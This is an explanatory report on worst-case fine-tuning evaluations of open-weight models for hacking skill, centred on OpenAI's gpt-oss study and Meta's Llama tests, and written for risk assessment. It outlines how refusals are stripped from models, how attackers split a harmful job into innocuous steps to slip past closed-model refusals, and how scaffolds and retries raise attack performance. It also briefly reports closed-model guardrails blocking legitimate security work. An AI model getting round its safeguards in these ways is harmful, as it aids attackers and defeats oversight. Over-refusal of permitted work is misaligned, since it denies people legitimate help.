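# Worst-case fine-tuning tests of open-weight AI models for cyber capability

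## Why open weights call for a different kind of safety test

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains a copy of its own model to be as good as possible at something harmful, then measures how good it has become. The developer does this before release to estimate the most that a skilled malicious user could get out of the model afterward. OpenAI calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning, and ran it for biology and hacking before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Meta has evaluated its Llama models with related methods.

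### What changes when a developer publishes weights

The weights of a language model are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. They hold what the model has learned and are stored as a file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

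With a closed model, the model file stays on the company's servers and users send their requests there, so the company can see and filter requests and block users. For example, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

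A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If someone finds a dangerous use a month later, the developer can release a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, since they run it on their own hardware.

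Anyone who has the weights can also continue training them, and this changes the testing problem most. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Someone who downloads it doesn't have to repeat that training and can use far less compute to change the model in one chosen direction.

### Fine-tuning, and why refusal rates mislead

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower range of material than it first learned from. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. A company might use its past replies to customers as the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For instance, a trainer could have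 a model repair broken programs and reward it each time a program passes its tests.

Developers use the same techniques to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and they commonly report how well this works. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output at least 96.7% of the time in every category, and it never failed in four of the eight. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, its scores ranged from 69% to 97%. These results are respectable and close to those of OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, and a company building a product on gpt-oss can use them to judge what to expect from it.

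Refusal tests tell us much less about a determined user than about an ordinary one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper behind the gpt-oss tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these tests examine only the released version of an open model, which an attacker can modify. After one further stage of training, their copy of gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

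In the starkest case, the released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. The version that OpenAI had trained for the purpose scored above the human expert baseline. A model can therefore refuse to answer and still contain a good deal of knowledge, and a test of refusals alone cannot measure how much.

Many users would not have to remove a model's refusals themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", a label for models already altered in this way. A search count is a loose measure and doesn't reflect quality, but it suggests that altered versions are easy to find.

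The recommendation to test for this before release goes back to 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed that they could cheaply undo the safety training of Meta's model without hurting its general ability. They urged developers to evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to publish weights.

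### Removing refusals and adding skill

A user can modify a model for harm in two ways. Refusal removal stops the model from declining harmful requests but does not add skills. Capability training is further training meant to improve a specific skill. It can extend what the model is able to do, but it requires suitable practice material and more computing power and expertise than refusal removal.

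Removing refusals matters less for hacking, because there is often little refusal to remove. Wallace and colleagues report that the original gpt-oss never refused a task in their hacking evaluations, and that o3, the closed OpenAI model they compared it with, refused 0.7% of the time. Removing refusals produced a large part of the gains on the biology questions, but it could not do the same on the hacking tasks.

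Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes cyber skills as inherently dual-use, because finding a weakness in a program is the first step both to exploiting it and to repairing it. Security staff routinely make requests that resemble an attacker's, and a model that declined them all would be of little use to defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents in 2026, the guardrails on Anthropic's closed models blocked its reverse-engineering work as a suspected attack, and the company turned to open-weight models instead.

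The figure of zero refusals calls for some caution because the evaluations were practice puzzles and simulated networks. A model may well refuse a blunt request to break into a named hospital. But an attacker can split the job into steps that each look like routine security work. Wallace and colleagues had this tactic in mind when they chose o3 to represent what closed models already offer.

Capability training is also hard to police because a firm that trains an open model to be more useful for authorised security testing may, without meaning any harm, make it better at carrying out attacks.

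### How developers measure hacking skill

The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking puzzle in which the player must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The player may have to find a weakness in the flag's encryption, exploit a flawed web server, or take apart a program that contains the flag. The format began as a human competition, and OpenAI sorts its challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional skill levels.

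CTF challenges are easy to run and score, but they are tidier than real attacks because the model starts with the information that there is a flag and that it can be found. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model's training data may include published solutions, in which case a high score reflects memory. Scores can also rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) cites OpenAI's figures of 27% on a CTF exercise for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

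A cyber range is a more demanding test, in which a model must chain many steps of an attack on a simulated computer network. One of the five ranges that OpenAI used for gpt-oss imitates an online retailer. Given only the final goal, the model has to get in through a flaw in the web shop, use login details it finds, and move to other machines, all in a sensible order. The weak point of most ranges is that nobody defends them, so a model can attack very conspicuously without being stopped.

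A model's score on either test depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance through training, tools or repeated attempts. The effect can be large even without retraining. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, gpt-oss-120b solved 47.9% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.4% at its highest.

Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan several steps. A simple scaffold lets the model type commands into a terminal and read the replies. A more elaborate one might record what the model has tried and split the job among several copies working at once. Developers build their own scaffolds, so CTF scores from two companies may not be comparable.

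Developers account for repeated attempts by reporting pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over twelve attempts, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once, and a model that solves it 1% of the time has about an 11% chance. OpenAI runs each CTF challenge 16 times and reports pass@12. Whether pass@12 is a suitable measure depends on the attacker. Someone probing a private copy of a program can fail as often as they like, while someone on a live network risks discovery with every failure.

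OpenAI warned that its gpt-oss scores are likely lower bounds, since a better scaffold or better elicitation could raise them substantially. This warning applies to all such scores.

### Capability thresholds

Developers can judge a test score against a capability threshold, a level of skill at which their own policy requires safeguards or forbids release. A policy might require protections against misuse before the release of any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most serious risks, sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. The policy is concerned with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

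A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that now keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do so by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws.

Critical also has two branches. In the first, a model equipped with tools can find flaws and write working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use, without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists.) In the second, the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

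At the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys the model outside the company, and must protect the model itself from theft. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards in place during development, and the policy calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Even the High requirement is hard to meet for an open-weight model, because the usual safeguards against misuse (monitoring, filters, account bans) work only while the company runs the model.

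Phrases in these definitions such as "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI has not always defined High the same way. In December 2025 it described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Assisting a human intruder is a lower bar than automating the operation, so a model could do the first without being able to do the second.

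The framework's wording may change again. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by 18 August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's models have also reached the framework's thresholds since the company tested gpt-oss in 2025, when it placed its best released models well below High in hacking. In August 2026 it listed GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, among those it had assessed at High, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra, also closed, its first model at Critical.

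### Two kinds of risk and two decisions

Testing a model against a fixed threshold of skill assesses its absolute risk, which is the total risk from what the released model can do, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do with available tools. Suppose a new open model can break into poorly maintained small-business networks, and a free model that everyone already has can do the same. The new release's marginal risk is close to zero, but its absolute risk is as high as the older model's. To estimate marginal risk, developers compare the model's scores with those of existing models, called reference models. People disagree about which of the two risks should govern a release.

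Worst-case tests are relevant to two decisions. The first is the developer's choice of whether to publish the weights. The developer can also stage the release, giving access first to vetted testers or through a hosted service, and publishing the weights later or not at all. It can train the model with its own best methods and can change its mind until it publishes the weights.

The other decision belongs to governments, which may restrict the publication of weights by law. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that conceded "real and distinct risks" in open-weight models and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. A government would be deciding for many developers at once, mostly about models it has not trained and may not have tested. Some of those models would come from companies abroad, and the government could not retrieve copies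 already in circulation by passing a later rule.

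## OpenAI's case that a worst-case test can justify release

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 along with a paper in which Wallace and colleagues explain how they tried to make the model dangerous and why the result reassured them. They argue that because attackers can modify an open-weight model, OpenAI should do so first, with better training tools than almost any attacker has. If the modified copy still performs worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and judged to be below its High threshold, then the copy is also below High. Releasing the open model would also give attackers little that they lacked, because anyone who could trick o3, or feed it a harmful task in harmless-looking pieces, already had a stronger tool.

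The claim about High holds only if OpenAI's training came close to the best anyone could do with the weights. The claim about attackers holds only if o3 is a fair stand-in for what they could already use. The rating of o3 itself must also be correct. OpenAI ran gpt-oss on the cyber evaluations it had earlier reported for o3, so any skill those evaluations don't measure would go unnoticed in both models.

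OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove the bottlenecks in their operations and so attack on a much larger scale. For that, a model has to carry out real attack work on its own, which takes much more than helping a human write code. OpenAI therefore measured how well the model works alone. It judged that the best models of mid-2025 were still well below expert offensive researchers and struggled to complete complex operations from start to finish.

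### The attacker OpenAI simulated

The simulated attacker knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training material for a harmful skill, and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing. Wallace and colleagues also assume the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Without this assumption, the test would have little point, because someone who could build such a model would gain little by downloading one.

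OpenAI's imagined attacker has a generous, seven-figure budget. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per processor-hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would also cost a seven-figure sum, about $4.2 million. The attacker therefore differs from a real developer of such a model mainly in expertise, data, and the ability to pay for all the experiments that precede a successful training run. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars is much weaker than this attacker.

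The researchers trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so they were probably better equipped than the attacker they were imitating. They expected targeted improvements in hacking but no great change in general ability, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks before release.

They worked only on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, and used a slightly earlier version than the one OpenAI released. The model card reports scores from the release version, so the scores in the two documents do not match exactly. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they thought the model was far from High there and that a little more training would not change this. They kept the tuned copies private and described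 the training only in outline, judging that the benefits of sharing this much outweighed the help it would give attackers.

### How OpenAI trained and examined the model

The training challenges came from public CTF competitions, including CSAW, SEKAI and Google's own contest. The researchers sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and left a fourth group uncategorised. They trained on all but the professional group, which gave them 264 challenges in cryptography, web attacks, forensics, reverse engineering, exploiting flaws in compiled programs, and some other fields. They kept the professional challenges for the final test, so that a good score would have to come from skill that carried over to unfamiliar and harder problems.

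A model that trains for too long on a few hundred puzzles can become better at those puzzles and worse at others. To guard against this, OpenAI used the model's scores on Cybench, an open-source set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop training, a method called early stopping. It first removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets. The professional set remained a clean test because nobody used its scores to choose which version of the model to report.

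During training the model worked in an isolated computing environment with a command line, common security-testing tools and a web browser. People publish solutions to old CTF challenges online, so the model could have used the browser to look up answers. To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search the web repeatedly for sites with solutions or source code for each challenge until the list seemed complete, then blocked those sites. It also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. OpenAI saw no case of the model cheating through its browser.

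Blocking websites does not stop a model from using solutions it memorised in its original training. Memorised solutions can only raise a score, so they don't weaken OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss did not reach High. But if o3 had seen more of the published solutions than gpt-oss had, its lead on CTF challenges would partly reflect memorisation.

OpenAI used five cyber ranges to test longer attacks. It rated one, an imitation online retailer, as medium difficulty and the other four as easy. In one easy range, the model must find a misconfiguration that gives it higher access rights in a small network. In another, it must set up remote control of an isolated machine. In a third, it must use a badly written web server to obtain cloud credentials, then use them to change a network rule. In the last, it must exploit a series of simple weaknesses in the right order to tamper with shared content.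 OpenAI acknowledges that the ranges are simpler than a real company's network.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company ran the cyber ranges under three conditions. In the normal condition, the model receives only the goal and a login key. In the second it also receives a rough plan, and in the third it receives part of the code needed to solve the scenario. The assisted conditions help show how close a failing model is to success, since a model that fails unaided but succeeds with a rough plan presumably lacks planning more than technical skill.

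The only reference model for hacking was o3. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary product version, because it rarely refused, and gave it no extra training. They argue that such differences in set-up mostly favour gpt-oss, so a model that still outscores it really is more capable. This is a sensible design, and for o3 it also reflects the real situation, because attackers cannot retrain a closed model the way they can retrain gpt-oss.

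OpenAI's researchers had no human baseline for these tests, but they expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges. In their view, a high score would not establish that a model had reached High, because puzzles and small simulated networks leave out much of what makes real systems hard to attack. But they considered a low score strong evidence that a model lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need, and the whole case for release depends on that inference.

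### What the tuned model could do

The training appeared to improve the model's score on the professional CTF challenges slightly, but the improvement was within the confidence intervals of the original model's score. OpenAI puts the tuned model three percentage points below o3 and describes the overall results as comparable to o3's. It reports no collegiate score for the tuned model, which had been trained on the collegiate challenges. The launch candidate for gpt-oss-120b, which did not have this training, came second to o3 on the collegiate challenges.

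The intervals behind "within the noise" are a little too narrow. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% confidence intervals, but they explain in a footnote that they resampled the model's attempts many times, recomputed the score each time, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose only the middle 90% of the resampled scores. A 95% interval would run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile and, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, would be about a fifth wider. Wider intervals make the gain from training even harder to tell apart from chance. They also weaken the evidence that the tuned model is below o3, since the gap is only three points and Wallace and colleagues say that some of their intervals are several points wide.

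OpenAI resampled attempts within each challenge but kept the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals do not show how much the score might change with a different set of professional puzzles. OpenAI also warns that the intervals can be lopsided. One reason is that resampling can drop a rare success but can't add one to a challenge the model never solved, so it tends to pull scores down. For example, if the model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts, drawing 16 times at random from those attempts, with replacement, misses the success about 36% of the time.

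The safest reading is that the tuned model was about as good as o3 at professional CTF challenges, or slightly worse. That is enough to support OpenAI's argument about the High threshold if o3 was far below it. OpenAI uses phrases such as "well below" but gives no figure, so readers have to trust it on the size of the margin.

In both the paper and the model card, all the models scored 0% on the cyber ranges when they worked unaided, which is OpenAI's main measure. Wallace and colleagues write that the models achieved 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies some success with a rough plan, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario, with or without hints. Differences between model versions could account for a small discrepancy, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

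OpenAI ran 30 trials for each of these evaluations. Zero successes in 30 independent trials on one range is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts, so zero successes on a single range is limited evidence of safety. The same result on five ranges is much stronger evidence. If the models also failed when they had a rough plan, as the model card indicates, their success rate without one was probably far below 9.5%.

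The zeros support OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below High, but not its claim that the model was weaker than o3, because o3 also scored zero.

In biology, by contrast, the same procedure raised the model's scores substantially. The tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model tested, but it scored below o3 on all but one internal benchmark. The researchers concluded that release might add a small amount of new biological risk, but they did not conclude the same about hacking.

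### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues explain the weak result by comparing it with biology, where most of the gains came from removing refusals and from browsing. In the cyber tasks there were no refusals to remove, and browsing was nearly useless for solving the challenges, even after training that rewarded the model for solving them with access to a browser. According to another AI model's classification of the attempts, the tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of them and found something helpful by browsing in only 4%.

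OpenAI's researchers found that most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged how long its tools would run before timing out, wasted time on slow commands, or gave up and guessed the flag. It made errors in calling tools and interpreting their output. In the cyber ranges, it made too little use of the hints it was given and often dropped a promising approach too early. These are weaknesses in carrying out any long task. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for such work, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred extra puzzles added little.

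OpenAI also tried to draw out more skill with supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3. Because examples written by a different model can be hard to learn from, it made a second version in which gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. Neither version improved the results. In a separate experiment, OpenAI changed the scaffold so that the model proposed several possible actions at each step and chose the best one, which produced only minor gains. The model card lists that experiment among the changes OpenAI made on the advice of outside reviewers.

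OpenAI reports that no extra method added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. But gpt-oss trails by only three points, on a test with intervals several points wide, so it does not need a large improvement to catch up. The evidence supports the claim that these particular methods helped little, but it does not establish that gpt-oss would stay behind o3 after a somewhat better effort.

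If OpenAI is right that general weaknesses in long tasks caused the failures, an attacker who collects more hacking puzzles is unlikely to get much further than OpenAI did, which supports the case for release. But this explanation also suggests that a determined attacker might do better by improving the scaffold. A scaffold that keeps track of time, stores partial results and stops the model from abandoning good leads would address the faults OpenAI observed. OpenAI's own scaffold was basic, offering a terminal and a browser, and its paper cites earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds, with several cooperating copies of a model, improved hacking performance. OpenAI gives this as one reason its tests may have underestimated what the model can do. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines five ways in which an attacker can improve a hacking agent further.

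Another reason OpenAI gives is that the training data was small and patchy. It covered cryptography well but contained no example of a real zero-day vulnerability. OpenAI's High threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets and flaws that matter in practice, so the model was trained on a simplified version of the relevant skill. A well-funded attacker who hired security experts to write realistic exercises might do better. Additional pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, could also supply knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot. OpenAI raises this mainly for biology, where it had filtered out some hazardous material.

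### How far repeated attempts could take an attacker

Attackers can also simply try again, which costs no training at all. OpenAI's pass@12 already allows for some of this, and the company has to estimate it from a record of 16 attempts. A common method is to ask how often twelve attempts, picked at random from those on record, would include at least one success. If n is the number of attempts on record and c the number of successes, the estimate for one challenge is

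pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* uses this formula. With 16 attempts and k = 12, a challenge that the model solved once counts as 75% solved, and a challenge that it solved twice counts as 95% solved. This is a lenient measure, which suits a test meant to find the most that a model can do.

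Wallace and colleagues then estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted a curve of this form to their scores, here written as a fraction:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula gives the usual probability of at least one success in k attempts. If α is below 1, later attempts add less than earlier ones. The paper uses this formula because retries of the same task are related and bring diminishing returns. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

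A simple calculation shows why the diminishing returns matter. Suppose that every challenge were equally hard and every attempt independent. To reach 75% after 367 attempts, the model would have to fail 367 times in a row on a given challenge with probability 0.25:

(1 − p)^367 = 0.25, so p ≈ 0.0038.

The model would then have about a 0.4% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. After twelve attempts it would have solved about 4% of the challenges (1 − (1 − 0.0038)^12).

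OpenAI plots the measured pass@12 in a chart, but its text gives only the score's distance from o3. The score must be above 4% if OpenAI saw the diminishing returns that its formula is meant to describe, because a curve that rises quickly at first, flattens, and passes 75% at attempt 367 has to lie above the equal-difficulty curve at attempt 12. With α at 0.5, for example, the formula gives a pass@12 of about 22%.

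The curve flattens in this way because the challenges differ in difficulty. The first few attempts solve the ones that suit the model, and later attempts are mostly retries of challenges on which it has little chance. If the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, each new round would solve the same fraction of the remaining challenges, and the curve would not have this shape. The table compares a set of equally hard challenges with an invented mixed set of 100, in which the model has a 30% chance per attempt on 20 challenges and a 0.32% chance on the other 80. Both sets reach about 75% after 367 attempts.

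| Attempts per challenge | All challenges equally hard (0.38% chance each) | Mixed set (20 at 30%, 80 at 0.32%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 12 | 4% | 23% |
| 100 | 31% | 42% |
| 367 | 75% | 75% |

By the twelfth attempt, the model has solved nearly all of the 20 easier challenges in the mixed set and hardly any of the hard ones. For the next 355 attempts, it works almost entirely on the hard ones. The average chance of success per attempt, about 6%, describes neither group well. If every challenge had that chance, the model would solve more than half of them within twelve attempts.

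The figure of 367 attempts is uncertain. If the curve is based on the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card, it extends to about 23 times as many attempts as the data cover. Sixteen attempts give very little information about hard challenges. A model with a 0.32% chance of solving a challenge per attempt would succeed at least once in 16 tries only about 5% of the time, so the challenge would usually look the same as one the model could never solve. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If some of the professional challenges are beyond it, the true curve might level off below 75%, and no number of attempts would be enough to reach that level.

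The paper is also inconsistent about the target. The text and appendix give 75% as the target for 367 attempts, but the chart's caption refers to reaching a "50% professional human level", also with hundreds of attempts. The authors say elsewhere that they have no human baseline. Under their formula, with any diminishing returns, a model that needs 367 attempts to reach 75% would reach 50% in fewer than 184. The caption and the text therefore most likely describe the same estimate, and one of the percentages is a mistake. If the correct target is 50%, the equal-difficulty calculation gives a chance of about 0.2% per attempt and a pass@12 of about 2%, and the reasoning about unequal difficulty does not change.

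The authors judge that well-resourced attackers searching open-source code for flaws in private may be able to make hundreds of attempts, so pass@12 probably understates what a patient attacker could do. OpenAI later raised a similar concern about its newer models. According to Axios, the company warned in December 2025 that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cyber risk, and linked the increase to models that can work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

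The warning also shows how quickly the evidence can become outdated. The authors found that poor time management and giving up too soon were among gpt-oss's main faults, but within four months OpenAI was describing long autonomous work as a strength of its latest models. The test covered one model at one time, so a developer with a stronger open model could not rely on its result.

### From the test result to the decision to release

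OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews evidence about severe risks, examined the results before release. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach a High rating in either hacking or biology, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's self-described "field-leading training stack". The group was judging absolute risk. A High rating would have required safeguards that OpenAI could hardly enforce on published weights.

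Wallace and colleagues write that their paper does not aim to make a final determination of the risk from releasing gpt-oss, since OpenAI also weighs threat models, available safeguards and other considerations. The original abstract says that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The version for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, replaces that statement with one about harm, saying that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from release is limited. Both versions fit the view that the test was one important piece of evidence among several. One of the outside reviewers, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), assessed the method but not the merits of release.

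The weakest part of OpenAI's cyber case is its treatment of marginal risk. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but for hacking it compared gpt-oss with no other open-weight model. OpenAI concludes that the marginal risk of release is small, citing both the model's absolute capability and its standing relative to existing open-weight models. Its evidence on relative standing comes entirely from biology.

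OpenAI could have closed at least part of this gap with modest effort. It could have run the released versions of the three models on the professional CTF challenges without any malicious fine-tuning, as it did for the equivalent comparison in biology. If the other models had scored about as well as gpt-oss, the case for release would have been considerably stronger. If gpt-oss had been clearly ahead, attackers who rely on models they can run privately would have gained something from it, even though o3 was better still.

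o3 cannot fully replace that comparison, because OpenAI may notice several hundred attempts at the same target and close the account. For an attack that needs only a few attempts, o3 is a reasonable stand-in for what attackers already have. It is less convincing for the patient searches in which, by the authors' own account, retries are most feasible.

OpenAI acknowledges that factors besides a model's scores could make it more useful to an attacker, such as how easy it is to fine-tune, how much it costs to run, and how often it invents facts. OpenAI's tests measure none of these directly. It also warns against relying on marginal risk alone. If each developer releases a model only slightly better than the last open one, open-weight models could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single release looking significant. OpenAI therefore wants developers to consider absolute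 risk as well.

Wallace and colleagues do not claim the argument will justify every future release. If capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, they expect even small open models may reach the High capability level, and a test like theirs would then count against publishing the weights. They call for new ways to keep releases safe, such as methods that prevent users from tuning a model toward particular harmful tasks, and for wider investment in society's defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

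## What Meta and other developers tested before publishing weights

Meta published strong open-weight models well before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and it also tested them for hacking ability. Its tests measured what a model could do, or help a person do, more or less as Meta had built it. In April 2026, Meta promised to go further by training a model in dangerous skills before publishing its weights. The promise did not cover Muse Glimmer, the open model Meta released four months later.

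### Llama 3 as an assistant and as an attacker

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's security tests of the Llama 3 family. It came out in July 2024, as Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. Four of the eight tests concern harm to outsiders, which matters most when deciding whether to publish weights. They cover phishing, help for human hackers, attacks that the model carries out alone, and the exploitation of flaws in small programs.

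To measure how much Llama 3 405B helps human hackers, the researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B available as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many attack phases each person completed, from scouting the network and finding a weakness to exploiting it and gaining higher access rights.

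With the model's help, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The researchers acknowledge that success rates varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. It could have missed a real improvement of around 22% among novices. Everyone also worked without the model first. Practice from that first hour may have made the model look more helpful than it was, while time pressure and reluctance to interrupt its answers may have made it look less helpful.

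For the autonomous test, the researchers gave Llama 3 a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and a Windows server with known vulnerabilities to attack. The model wrote commands one at a time, using the output of each to write the next, as it worked through the stages of a simulated ransomware attack. Over 85 runs, it was good at finding open ports and network services but failed to use them to gain access to the server. It sometimes identified a vulnerability but struggled to choose and apply the right technique. Every attempt to run an exploit failed, and the model showed no ability to maintain access or affect machines on the network.

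If the 85 runs were independent, a true success rate above about 3.5% would very probably have produced at least one success. The larger doubt is whether the test drew out the model's full ability. Wan and colleagues note that they did not try fine-tuning, extra tools, document retrieval, more elaborate agent designs, or prompts that make a model reason or plan before acting. They accept that attackers who put effort into these methods might do better. The result therefore covers only the stock model in a minimal scaffold and does not show how much training on hacking tasks would have added.

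In its phishing test, Meta used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that refusals would not hide the models' ability. Another language model played the victim in 250 test cases for each model. Human graders scored a small sample for persuasion and gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, 2.90 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

On the small vulnerable programs, Llama 3 405B did better than GPT-4 Turbo, averaging 0.49 against 0.40 across six categories. Nearly all of that lead comes from SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through ordinary input, where Llama scored 0.77 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.24. Both models average about 0.44 across the other five categories, and both scored 0.04 on buffer overflows, a classic memory flaw. The models worked without tools or a scaffold, and the researchers cite work at Google in which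 tools and scaffolding improved results.

The paper is reassuring about release largely because it found the risks similar to those of other leading models. Its reference models included the open-weight Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B, which is an improvement on OpenAI's design for gpt-oss, which had no open-weight reference model for hacking. But none of the models in the comparison had been trained to carry out attacks, and some models may gain more from such training than others.

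Wan and colleagues also recommend that companies hosting the model add Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta released alongside it, but anyone who runs the weights privately can leave the filter out.

### Llama 4 and Code World Model

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, an adapted copy of Meta's model card, Meta investigated whether the model could enable catastrophic outcomes. It identified the skills that would automate an attacker's operations or make a human attacker faster and more skilled, then devised challenges for those skills and ran them on Llama 4 and peer models. The tests focused on automating cyberattacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and automating harmful workflows.

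Microsoft's copy gives no scores, does not name the peer models, and does not mention training the model for cyberattacks. The fine-tuning it describes was for safety and tone, including making Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests. Readers cannot tell from it how far Llama 4 was from a dangerous level, or how hard Meta tried to draw out its skills. Meta's policy at the time barred the release of any model it rated high-risk, so if Meta applied the policy to Llama 4, publishing the weights implied a rating of moderate.

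Meta gave a clearer reason for not assessing malicious fine-tuning of Code World Model, a research model for programming whose weights it published later in 2025. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It found the model weaker than other open-weight models and inferred that publishing it was safe.

OpenAI had assumed a skilled and well-funded attacker. Meta's assessment did not measure what such an attacker could do with Code World Model. Its comparison with other models is still somewhat reassuring, because an expert attacker would have had little reason to retrain a weak model when stronger ones were free to download. This reasoning holds only while Code World Model remains weaker than those models.

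### Meta's 2025 framework

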